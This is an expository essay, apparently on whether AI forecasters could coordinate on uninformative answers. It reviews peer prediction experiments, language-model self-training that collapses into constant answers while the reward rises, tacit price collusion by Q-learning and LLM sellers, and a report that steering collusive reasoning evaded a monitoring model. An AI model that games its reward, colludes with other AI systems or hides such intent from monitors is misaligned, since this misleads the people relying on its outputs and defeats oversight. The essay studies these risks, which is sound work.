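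Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, turned this idea into a game. Some children call at a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20 per cent of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70 per cent are. All the other sweets are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he compares each child's claim with that of another child picked at random and pays, in dollars:

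| | Other child claims M&M's | Other child claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Child claims M&M's | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Child claims gummy bears | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Suppose the other children are honest. A child who received M&M's can work out that another child has a 59 per cent chance of having them too. The child earns 0.92 on average by claiming M&M's and 0.67 by claiming gummy bears. A child who received gummy bears earns 0.90 on average by saying so and 0.57 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which children earn 0.91 on average.

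If the other children claim M&M's whatever they received, a child earns 1.50 for claiming M&M's and 0.30 for claiming gummy bears, so each child does best to claim M&M's too. Everyone then earns about 65 per cent more than if they were all honest, and the clown learns nothing about the house. Always claiming gummy bears is also an equilibrium, in which each child earns 1.20.

This problem was common. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), early schemes had uninformative equilibria that paid better than honesty. Gao and colleagues point out that no payment rule of this kind can eliminate uninformative equilibria, because such rules compare claims only with other claims, not with the sweets.

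### What the players did

Gao and colleagues recruited players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games. Under four of the payment rules, groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not communicate, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each player earned a dollar plus their average payment per round. Gao and colleagues inferred the players' strategies with a statistical model. A simpler method that compared only claims with sweets gave almost the same results.

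| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that settled on constant answers | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule above | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | 46% (all M&M's) | 5% or fewer |
| Equal pay for matching on either sweet | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.80 | Under 5% (three against one) | None |
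| Unanimity pays very little | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout the game, and another third switched to doing so partway through. The second rule made the two constant answers equally profitable, in the hope that players wouldn't agree on one. Many groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55 per cent of sweets). Some players said afterwards that they had noticed this and used it to coordinate. The bank's forecasters could settle on 0.1 or 0.9 in the same way.

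The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on constant answers but did not get them to report honestly. Under the third, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. When the researchers instead paid people a flat 0.90 a round, two thirds reported honestly in every round, although honesty earned them nothing extra.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, concludes that peer prediction made things worse here by rewarding people for coordinating on untruthful answers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people on flat pay played alone, with no one to match and no view of anyone else's claims. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that honest reporting took little effort in this game, and that the researchers told players the payments but not that honesty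 was an equilibrium. A real surveyor would have good reason to tell them. There is also some evidence in favor of such methods. In a survey that Gao and colleagues cite, more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when the researchers used a related method, Bayesian truth serum.

### Scoring across several tasks

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in which each person reports on several items. In its simplest form, a person earns a point for agreeing with a peer about an item they both saw, and loses a point if their report on a second item matches the peer's report on a third. Reports on different items can match only by chance or habit, so the penalty cancels the points a person would earn from habit alone.

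In the sweets example, two honest children at the same house agree 63 per cent of the time and two at different houses agree 50.5 per cent of the time, so an honest child earns 0.125 points on average. If all the children always claim M&M's, they agree every time in both comparisons and earn nothing. A child who always claims M&M's when the others are honest also earns nothing.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* extends the method to questions with more than two possible answers. Under its assumptions, no joint strategy earns a higher reward than honest reporting, and strategies that ignore what people saw earn a strictly lower one.

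Two gaps remain. The first is that if all the children swap the names of the sweets, they agree exactly as often as honest children do and also earn 0.125. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes, honesty can never earn strictly more than such agreed relabellings. This problem is fairly mild because a reader who knows about the swap loses no information.

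The other gap is more serious. Suppose the children claim M&M's at even-numbered houses and gummy bears at odd-numbered ones. They always agree when reporting on the same house and agree half the time when reporting on different houses, so they earn 0.5 points, four times what they would earn by being honest. The guarantee for honesty assumes that people respond only to what they privately saw, so it doesn't cover this case. The house-number rule resembles the forecaster that chose at random which banks to warn about, because the answers vary from case to case and look informative but contain no information about the sweets. Copies of one language model would probably be prone to this, since they tend to react in the same way to superficial features of a question.

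*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) applies the same logic to forecasting. It describes markets that score forecasters against a later forecaster's report instead of the event, and pay each one only for the improvement over the previous report's score. Repeating the same uninformative number is still an equilibrium if everyone expects everyone else to do so, but only the first forecaster earns anything from it. It remains uncertain whether such rewards improve real long-range forecasts. The 2024 review discusses a 2020 attempt and finds its evidence unconvincing, partly because every group of Mechanical Turk workers in the trial had a larger average error than a random guesser.

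### Training a language model on its own votes

Developers usually train language models to reason by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding correct ones. Majority-vote training dispenses with the answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this procedure:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems.
2. For each problem, a program takes the most common final answer as the label.
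3. Every solution that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other solution earns 0.
4. An update makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model then votes on the next problems.

The method can work because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct solutions reach the same answer. If a model gets a problem right 40 per cent of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, the correct answer wins the vote and becomes the label. Rewarding that answer can then raise the model's accuracy on the problem from 40 per cent towards 100.

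He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how repeated updates change a model's answers to a single problem. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the current model. After each vote, the optimal update multiplies the probability of every solution that ends in the winning answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of the winning answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β) with each update.

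Suppose the factor is 2 and the winning answer starts with a probability of 0.4. Its odds go from 2 to 3, to 4 to 3, to 8 to 3, and after five rounds its probability is above 0.95. The other answers all become less likely, but their probabilities stay in the same proportions to one another. Actual training takes only a small step towards the best response in each round, so the change is slower. But if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its probability, the model ends up giving that answer every time. With enough samples, the same answer usually does keep winning, because the leading answer becomes harder to overtake.

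This calculation is the same whether or not the winning answer is correct. If the model initially gives a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent of the time, training reduces its accuracy on that problem to zero.

He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward based on confidence instead of a vote. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's original preference, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed two wrong answers to right ones and one right answer to a wrong one. However, training on one problem could help with others. In a further test, the model was trained on any one of six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

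### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

The early gains from majority-vote training are real, since researchers measure them against correct answers to problems the model has not trained on. Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on held-out competition problems as before training. On two of the training sets, its accuracy matched that from training with an answer key.

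The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 mostly harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with an answer key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with the key. Accuracy then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text and the answer 1. All its solutions agreed, so it earned the highest possible reward. As with the bank, the score had improved because the target had become easier to predict.

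The theory for a single problem predicts one fixed answer per problem, but the model gave the same answer to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends only on agreement, so giving the same response to every question is an optimal solution. Such a response is also easy to learn. Switching to a universal answer can eventually raise the average reward from 0.3 to 1 on a hard problem where only 30 per cent of solutions agree, but only from 0.9 to 1 on an easy problem where 90 per cent agree. This would help to explain why the model collapsed sooner on the harder problems.

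*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority-vote training helped only the maths-specialised models tested. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, improved for a while on science problems but collapsed after 500 updates. At update 846, for example, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution of a given strength needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and in another problem it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer and earned full reward.

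In these examples, the model could still solve the problem, but the answer it reported no longer followed from its reasoning. A forecaster trained this way could likewise work out a good probability and then publish the same number for every question. Two solutions are too few to show how often this happens, and the model in the other experiment produced gibberish, which suggests that collapse can also destroy the reasoning.

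In experiments by He and colleagues, who varied the settings of five methods that reward a model for agreement or confidence, performance eventually fell under nearly all of them, though at different times. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short answers, since each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

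Majority-vote training is safer on small sets of problems. When Shafayat and colleagues applied it to the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They suggest that the model soon gave consistent answers to each problem, so every solution received the same reward and training stopped changing the model. The trained model was only modestly more accurate than a majority vote of the untrained model's answers, so much of the benefit probably came from raising the accuracy of single answers to that of the original vote.

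### Keeping an outside check

One simple fix is to take all the votes before training starts. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model label the DAPO problems and then trained on those fixed labels. Accuracy rose about as much as with live voting and remained stable. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer, only by matching the original votes. However, any mistakes in those votes stay in the training labels.

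Shafayat and colleagues also tried stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to detect when performance peaked. Holding back 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset was enough, but this method still requires some correct answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three full passes through the data, although they say collapse could still happen with more training.

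A better starting model can help too. Rahman and colleagues further trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model's accuracy, whereas the accuracy of a standard instruction-trained version of the same model stayed flat or fell. Using final solutions without the reasoning did not work.

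Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, tried to make the reward harder to exploit. They note that a model could fool a majority vote by answering 0 to every maths problem. Their method also uses the intermediate steps, giving more reward when these already point towards the solution's final answer. A solution whose steps lead to 68.4 but whose final answer is 0 should score badly. On one set of maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 68.2 per cent, compared with 67.8 for majority-vote training and 67.4 for a standard method that used an answer key. The advantage is small, and because the reward still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, a model could in principle learn to make its steps point to 0 as well.

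He and colleagues put more hope in checks that don't depend on the model's opinion. A computer can run a program against tests, check a formal proof in the proof assistant Lean, or test a proposed integral numerically. Checking a solution this way is easy even when finding it is very hard, and the check stays just as strict as the model improves. Forecasts can't be checked this quickly because the outcome may be years away. If people act on the forecasts, the outcome also depends on what was forecast.

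### Bonuses for rare answers

Another approach is to add a bonus for exploration, so that the model's answers don't all become the same. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how large this bonus must be. Suppose seven of eight solutions give the majority answer, and each of the seven receives an agreement reward of 1. If the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, each of the seven also receives 0.13c, while the eighth solution, which gives a different answer, receives 2.08c. The eighth solution's total reward is higher when c is above about 0.51, and the majority answer then stops becoming more common.

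How large the bonus must be also depends on when the developer adds it. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by how much they vary. A bonus added after this division must be about two to three times as large as one added before it.

To test this, Hwang and Hwang trained a small maths model on 128 problems, half of them chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong. Without a bonus, the model settled on one answer for 66 to 79 per cent of the problems they counted. With c set to 0.6 and the bonus added before the division, it did so for at most 2 per cent. When the same bonus was added after the division, it did so for 62 to 77 per cent.

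With the properly placed bonus, at least one of 32 solutions was correct for 71 per cent of problems, compared with 56 per cent without it. But a single solution was correct 37 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without the bonus and 35 per cent before training. When a separate model picked the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 57 per cent with the bonus and 53 per cent without. The untrained model reached 60 per cent, so anyone who already had a good way to choose among answers would have done better without the training on these problems.

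Too much exploration can make a model's answers uninformative. Hwang and Hwang also analyse a term that pulls the probabilities of ten possible answers towards equality. If the term's weight is below 0.1, the model almost always settles on the answer it initially favoured. Above about 0.28, the model ends up giving all ten answers equally often, which is no more informative than always giving the same one. Between those weights, the result depends on the model's starting probabilities.

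A bonus of this sort cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one if it treats all answers alike. If the correct answer starts out less probable than a wrong one, the two would have to become equally probable before the correct answer could overtake it. But training would treat two equally probable answers the same from then on, so they would stay equal. The same reasoning applied backwards shows that they must also have been equal from the start. The correct answer can therefore approach the wrong one in probability but never pass it. Reversing their order requires a signal that treats correct and incorrect answers differently, such as one from a verifier.

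This proof considers one problem at a time. In a real model, an update for one problem also changes the answers to others, so the order can change, though not necessarily in favour of the correct answer.

### Is this coordination?

The players on Mechanical Turk coordinated in the ordinary sense. Each chose separately and could have gone against the group, and many changed their strategy after seeing what the others claimed. The 32 solutions in majority-vote training aren't independent in this way. One set of weights produces all of them, and each update changes those shared weights, so there are no separate participants who could refuse to go along or would need to guess what the others will do. The process is closer to asking one person the same question 32 times and rewarding consistent answers.

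Shared weights are a simpler explanation than coordination for the spread of one answer across different problems. Hwang and Hwang trained a model to answer each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and its answers to most of them settled on the same letter. Some answers that had already settled on one letter later switched to another. The questions had nothing in common that would make one letter right for all of them, but training adjusted the same weights for every question, so an update that made a letter more likely for one question could make it more likely for the others.

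Majority-vote training is therefore weak evidence that separately trained forecasters would settle on a useless consensus. It is better evidence of what happens when a developer scores a forecaster against the consensus of its own copies. Such training can produce a constant forecast even if the copies don't reason about how their decisions are linked, as they might in the forecasting game.

Separate models would find it harder than copies to settle on a constant answer. Suppose five models, each with its own weights, earn rewards for matching the group's most common answer. If one of them starts to answer 0 while the other four agree on something else, it loses its reward, and its next update pushes it back. This is less of an obstacle on hard questions, where the models rarely agree and a model loses little reward by trying a constant. He and colleagues list one method, RLCCF, that already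 pools votes from several models. Training such a group on questions of varying difficulty, with a separate update for each model, would be a fairer test of whether rewards for agreement make AI systems coordinate.

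## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn not to compete

In majority-vote training, a single model produces all the solutions that agree with one another, whereas pricing algorithms belong to rival firms and each learns separately to maximize its owner's profit. Yet in many simulations these algorithms keep prices high together, even though they can't communicate and weren't told to cooperate. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is the best-studied case of tacit coordination between learning systems, so it is the natural place to look for evidence about forecasters who could all gain by exaggerating.

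### How two pricing algorithms learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the first clear demonstration. Their algorithms use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. Here a situation is a set of recent prices, the program's own and its rival's. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates one cell:

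new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose a cell holds an estimate of 6, the program has just earned 0.34, and the best value in the next situation is 6.2. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the cell rises to about 6.02. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes tries one at random to learn what happens.

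The market has two firms with the same costs, and customers move gradually towards the cheaper product. In the standard version, each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive level, each firm charges its best price given the other's, which is about 1.47, and earns 0.223 per potential customer. If they acted as a monopoly, both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337. Economists often scale profits so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

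A firm can earn more by undercutting a rival's high price. If one firm charges 1.92, the other does best to charge about 1.66, which earns it 0.412 and leaves the first firm with 0.201. The algorithms nevertheless settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price after both had settled. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Each algorithm had learned purely by trial and error, over hundreds of thousands of rounds, that undercutting is followed by a price war. Adding competitors weakened the effect, but it remained substantial with three or four firms.

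### High prices without punishment

High prices can also come from algorithms that have failed to learn the best response. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs raised prices by restricting output, even when they had no memory and were designed to maximize only immediate profit. Programs without memory can't punish rivals because they have no record of what those rivals did in the last round. Yet they restricted output more than programs with memory and foresight did.

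Pricing software can make a similar mistake if it estimates demand while ignoring competitors. In the market above, a firm that raises its price by 0.10 from the competitive level loses about 21 per cent of its customers if its rival's price stays the same, but only about 3 per cent if its rival raises its price at the same time. If the two firms' prices often happen to move together, each firm's software will estimate that customers hardly respond to price, and will set its price too high.

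Calvano and colleagues argue that this kind of failure matters less in practice because firms would soon replace software that misses easy profits. That is reasonable when the mistake is easy to find, but less so when profits are noisy, or when every firm benefits from the shared mistake and has no reason to look for it.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) proposes three tests, beyond high profits, of whether algorithms have learned not to compete. In its simulations, generators bid to supply power and see only their own results and the public prices, not one another's bids. The tests are whether the others punish a generator that starts to compete, whether the high prices weaken when the generators learn with little memory and little concern for the future, and whether undercutting would raise a generator's profit at first but reduce it by more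 later. The high profits fitted this pattern in some simulations but not necessarily in others.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

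Adoption raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a 2020 working-paper version, Assad put the increase at 9 per cent in markets with competition and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both adopted, with no change where only one did.

If the software had raised margins only by estimating demand better, stations with no competitors should have benefited too. The results therefore suggest that the software changed how stations competed. They can't show whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts or had made compatible mistakes, because nobody could force a station to cut its price and observe how a nearby competitor's software responded.

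### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds, because their training data already contains a good deal about price wars. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put copies of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters into the same kind of market. Each seller received its costs but not the demand formula. It also received up to 100 past rounds of its own results and, in most versions, its rivals' prices. In every round it wrote a price, its reasons and a plan for later rounds.

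The researchers made a seller patient or short-sighted by telling it how much to value future profits. They ran each version ten times and stopped each run once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
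| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one can see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| A patient model and a smaller patient model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Did not settle |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | Did not settle |
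| Three patient models | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient models | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient models | 1.51 | 3% | Did not settle |

Where prices did not settle, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the final round.

The two patient models got about 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, even though their prices rose only about three quarters of the way to the monopoly price. Their written reasoning often mentioned stability and the danger of a price war. Differences in patience, information or type of algorithm weakened the effect, but a difference in size did not. The larger model tended to set the price, and the smaller one followed.

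Keppo and colleagues compare every group with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. If the demand formula stays the same as sellers join, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The groups charged about 46, 23 and 15 per cent more than those prices. The three sellers' average of 2.00 equals the monopoly price for three. Five sellers still failed to settle on a common price, but their prices were further above the competitive level than the figure of 3 per cent suggests.

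Some of the high prices may also be mistakes. In one run between a patient and a short-sighted model, the patient one charged about 1.65 and the other about 1.60. The short-sighted model would have made the most immediate profit by charging about 1.55, and it had no reason to charge more, although the mistake cost it only about 1 per cent of its profit. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments can't identify how the models come to keep prices high.

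Telling language models not to collude has had mixed results. *Position* (2026), which argues that such models should have to be certified before they make market decisions, reports that DeepSeek-R1 sellers still tended towards tacit collusion when their instructions forbade it. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions. *Position* also reports that researchers could steer a model's written reasoning towards collusion or competition, and that another language model could not detect this from the text. If so, reading a forecaster's explanations may not reveal whether it is exaggerating along with other forecasters.

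### One seller who stays out

Real markets usually include some people who set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models such a market mathematically. The cheapest seller gets every customer, costs are zero, and prices run from 0 to 1. The AI sellers start with strategies that none can gain much by changing alone, and such strategies can support any price up to 1. A person then takes over pricing for one seller and follows a no-regret strategy, which does about as well over time as the best single fixed price would have done.

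Suppose there are N sellers and the person replaces one whose profit was no higher than the median. Collina and colleagues prove that the average market price is then at most

(ln N + 1)/N

That limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. The proof compares what a seller earns before and after switching to a no-regret algorithm. In a large group, a typical seller earns very little before the switch. Afterwards, it always captures a reasonable share of whatever profit remains in the market, however many rivals it has. If prices stayed high, switching would therefore have been very profitable, and the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

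More defectors lower the limit further. With M defectors, it is M/e^(M−1), or about 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five, no matter which sellers defect. But the result assumes that the AI sellers chose their strategies without knowing who would defect. Collina and colleagues show that if these sellers can adapt to who defects, prices can stay high with any number of sellers.

### Traders who hold back what they know

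Collusion between traders can keep information out of market prices as well as transfer money, because a price reflects what traders know only if they act on it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) measured this loss of information in a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

Each round has a new asset, such as an option about to expire. Two speculators know what it will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell it for reasons unrelated to its value, and a third group of investors just buys more when the price is below the asset's usual value and less when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders from the speculators and noise traders and sets the price. When the speculators buy, they push the price up and reduce their own profit on each unit.

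Suppose the asset is usually worth 1 but is now worth 2, and each extra order raises the price by the same amount. Two competing speculators would buy until the average price was 1.67. A cartel would stop at 1.50 and earn 12.5 per cent more, leaving the price further from the asset's actual value.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that remember only the last asset's value and price. With little noise and many of the simple investors, the programs reached about 0.75 on the scale from competition to cartel, and their profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. In the example, this outcome corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which widens the gap between the price and the true value from 0.33 to 0.42. The gap therefore grows by about a quarter, a larger proportional increase than the rise in profits.

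Dou and colleagues measure how much a price reveals by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders. In the example, the speculators trade 12.5 per cent less than they would if they competed, which lowers this measure by about 23 per cent.

The programs trade cautiously for different reasons depending on the amount of noise. When there is little noise, the last price shows whether both traded cautiously. If it moved only moderately towards the asset's value, they trade cautiously again. If it moved too far, both trade aggressively in the next round and less so in the one after, and both lose profit.

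The researchers tested this by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order worth 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on later behaviour. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent set off about the same burst of aggressive trading. The programs' only information was the price, so they carried out this punishment even though neither had caused the price to move. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

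With heavy noise, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did, and this kind of punishment stops working. Profits still stayed well above the competitive level because of a bias in how the programs learn. An aggressive trade is a large bet, so bad luck can turn it into a large loss. The program then gives that trade a low value and stops making it, so it gets no further results to correct the estimate. After good luck, the program repeats the trade, and later results correct the estimate. Over time, the programs tend to undervalue aggressive trades, and they all become too cautious.

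To confirm that punishment wasn't involved, the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for one round. That program earned more at the other's expense, but the other didn't react, and the first immediately returned to cautious trading. The same happened at any level of noise when there were few simple investors, because prices then contained too little information for punishment to work.

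Both mechanisms make prices less informative, move them further from true values, and make the market less liquid. Having more speculators weakens both mechanisms. More noise weakens punishment but strengthens the bias, so extra profit is lowest at moderate levels of noise. Patience matters for punishment but has little effect on the bias.

If regulators limited the programs' memory, the programs would find it harder to punish each other, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could make the learning bias worse. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that programs that forget past results faster earn more from the bias.

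In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and these programs have none. Calvano and colleagues also reserve the word for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. The label matters for the law, but people who use the price to judge what an asset is worth lose information whatever it is called.

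### How much forecasters would gain

Forecasters could exaggerate together for the same reason that sellers keep prices high, since each does better when the others hold back from the choice that is best for them individually. (Settling on one of the bank's predictable fixed points is a separate matter, since it needs no punishment.)

Forecasters gain much less than sellers, at least in the example used earlier, where each extra point in the published forecast raises the true probability by 0.4 points. Moving from their usual reports to the best joint exaggeration raises two forecasters' scores by 1.7 per cent, while moving from competition to monopoly raises two sellers' profits by 51 per cent. The percentage depends partly on where the scale starts, since a forecaster can always score 0.5 under the quadratic score by reporting 50 per cent. Counting only the part of the score above 0.5,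 the gain is about a third.

Discovering this gain by trial and error would be very slow, because a single yes-or-no outcome moves the score far more than the exaggeration does. A pair of forecasters would need about 20,000 questions at each level of exaggeration to tell the two average scores apart with reasonable confidence. Real forecasting questions are too few for this, although simulated ones could be numerous enough. A model that could work out the gain by reasoning, as the language-model sellers seem to have done with price wars, would not need those trials.

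Forecasters are also less likely than pricing algorithms to learn from the effects of their own choices. A pricing algorithm learns from profits that its own prices affected, whereas many forecasters train only on questions that were already settled.

### More forecasters are a weaker safeguard than more sellers

The number of players matters in both settings, but much more for sellers. The model used by Keppo and colleagues gives a general formula for how patient the players must be if they respond to any defection by competing forever:

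minimum discount factor = (D − C) / (D − C + r(C − N))

Here C is the payoff when everyone cooperates, D is the payoff from defecting while the others cooperate, N is the payoff when nobody cooperates, and r is the probability that the others notice a defection. The table applies this formula to the standard pricing market and the forecasting example, assuming players notice every defection.

| Number of players | Minimum discount factor, sellers | Minimum discount factor, forecasters |
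|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Very many | Close to 1 | 0.64 |

With two players, cooperation is easier for sellers than for forecasters. With five it is about equally easy for both, and with more than five it is easier for forecasters. Sellers have to divide the monopoly profit, so each one's share shrinks as the group grows, while a seller who undercuts the rest can still take many of their customers. Forecasters don't have to divide anything, because a more predictable outcome can raise everyone's score, however many forecasters there are.

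An outsider also does less damage to a group of forecasters than to a group of sellers. In the market studied by Collina and colleagues, one seller with a lower price gets every customer. But if nine of ten equally weighted forecasters report 80 per cent and the tenth is honest, the tenth reports 67.5 per cent and the newspaper publishes 78.75 per cent. The honest forecaster scores better than the others, whose scores each worsen by only about 0.006. It disrupts the arrangement only if the others respond to it, or if readers notice its better record and switch to it.

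### Spotting and punishing a defector

Whether forecasters can spot a defector depends on what the newspaper publishes. Each forecaster knows its own report, so if there are only two, either can work out the other's from the exact average. In the earlier example with ten forecasters, one defection lowered the average only from 80 per cent to about 78.8. If the newspaper publishes the exact figure, the others can still see that someone has defected, though not who, and they can all respond by no longer exaggerating. An exact average is better for monitoring than the price in Dou and colleagues' market because the average contains no noise.

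A newspaper that rounded its average to the nearest five points would hide that departure, since 78.8 and 80 would both appear as 80. Hiding departures in this way would do more to prevent exaggeration than a small change in the group's size. If players notice only one defection in ten, the minimum discount factor for two players rises from 0.39 to 0.87 for sellers and from 0.57 to 0.93 for forecasters. However, readers would get a less precise forecast, and as the traders showed, hiding past behaviour stops only the cooperation that depends on punishment.

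Forecasters with different information could also punish each other for honest changes of mind. If one lowers its report because it has learned something reassuring about the bank, the others see the same fall in the average as if it had defected. The trading programs similarly punished each other for the noise traders' orders. A lower report is easier to recognise as a defection if every forecaster reads the same news.

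Punishment is weaker among forecasters than among sellers. A seller willing to sell at cost can push its rival's profit from the competitive level of 0.223 down to about 0.07. A forecaster can guarantee itself a score of 0.5 by reporting 50 per cent, so no group of forecasters can push its score lower. Two forecasters score 0.536 by exaggerating together, so the worst possible punishment lowers a forecaster's score by 0.036 a round. To carry it out, the punisher would have to make the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, which would usually require it to make a badly wrong forecast.

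### When the players are copies

Similarity between the systems probably favours joint exaggeration more than any other feature does. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm with the same settings, and in the earlier version they call this similarity "instrumental, though not necessary". The experiments by Keppo and colleagues fit that view, since prices fell when the sellers had different goals, saw different information or used different kinds of algorithm.

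Rival firms may differ in all these ways, but forecasters scored by the same rule share a goal by design and may read the same news. If they are also copies of one model, they may treat their reports as linked and exaggerate without needing to watch or punish one another. Using different models would help, but the leader-and-follower result suggests that a large and a small model from the same family might not be enough.

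The learning bias found among traders would probably discourage exaggerated forecasts. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster's score depends on whether the event happens by a margin of 1.2 for a report of 80 per cent, 0.6 for 65 per cent and zero for 50 per cent. Bold forecasts are therefore riskier, as aggressive trades are for a speculator. Forecasters that learned by trial and error, and dropped a report after a few unlucky results, would tend to drift towards 50 per cent. When people follow the forecasts, this drift would make the outcome less predictable and lower every forecaster's score, so the forecasters would not profit from caution as the traders do. Their readers would still lose information, because a forecaster with good evidence that a bank is safe would tend to avoid reporting a probability close to zero.

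## Prediction markets and the AI forecasters now using them

People who bet on speeches, product launches or elections can sometimes change what they are betting on, unlike the trading programs in the last section, whose orders could not change the value of the assets they bet on. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, a dollar if an event happens, and readers take a price of 30 cents to mean a 30 per cent chance. A trader can interfere by pushing the price away from the true probability (price manipulation) or by changing the event itself (outcome manipulation). Outcome manipulation, when it works, makes the market's forecast right, so a record of accurate prices can't rule it out.

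### How long a false price lasts

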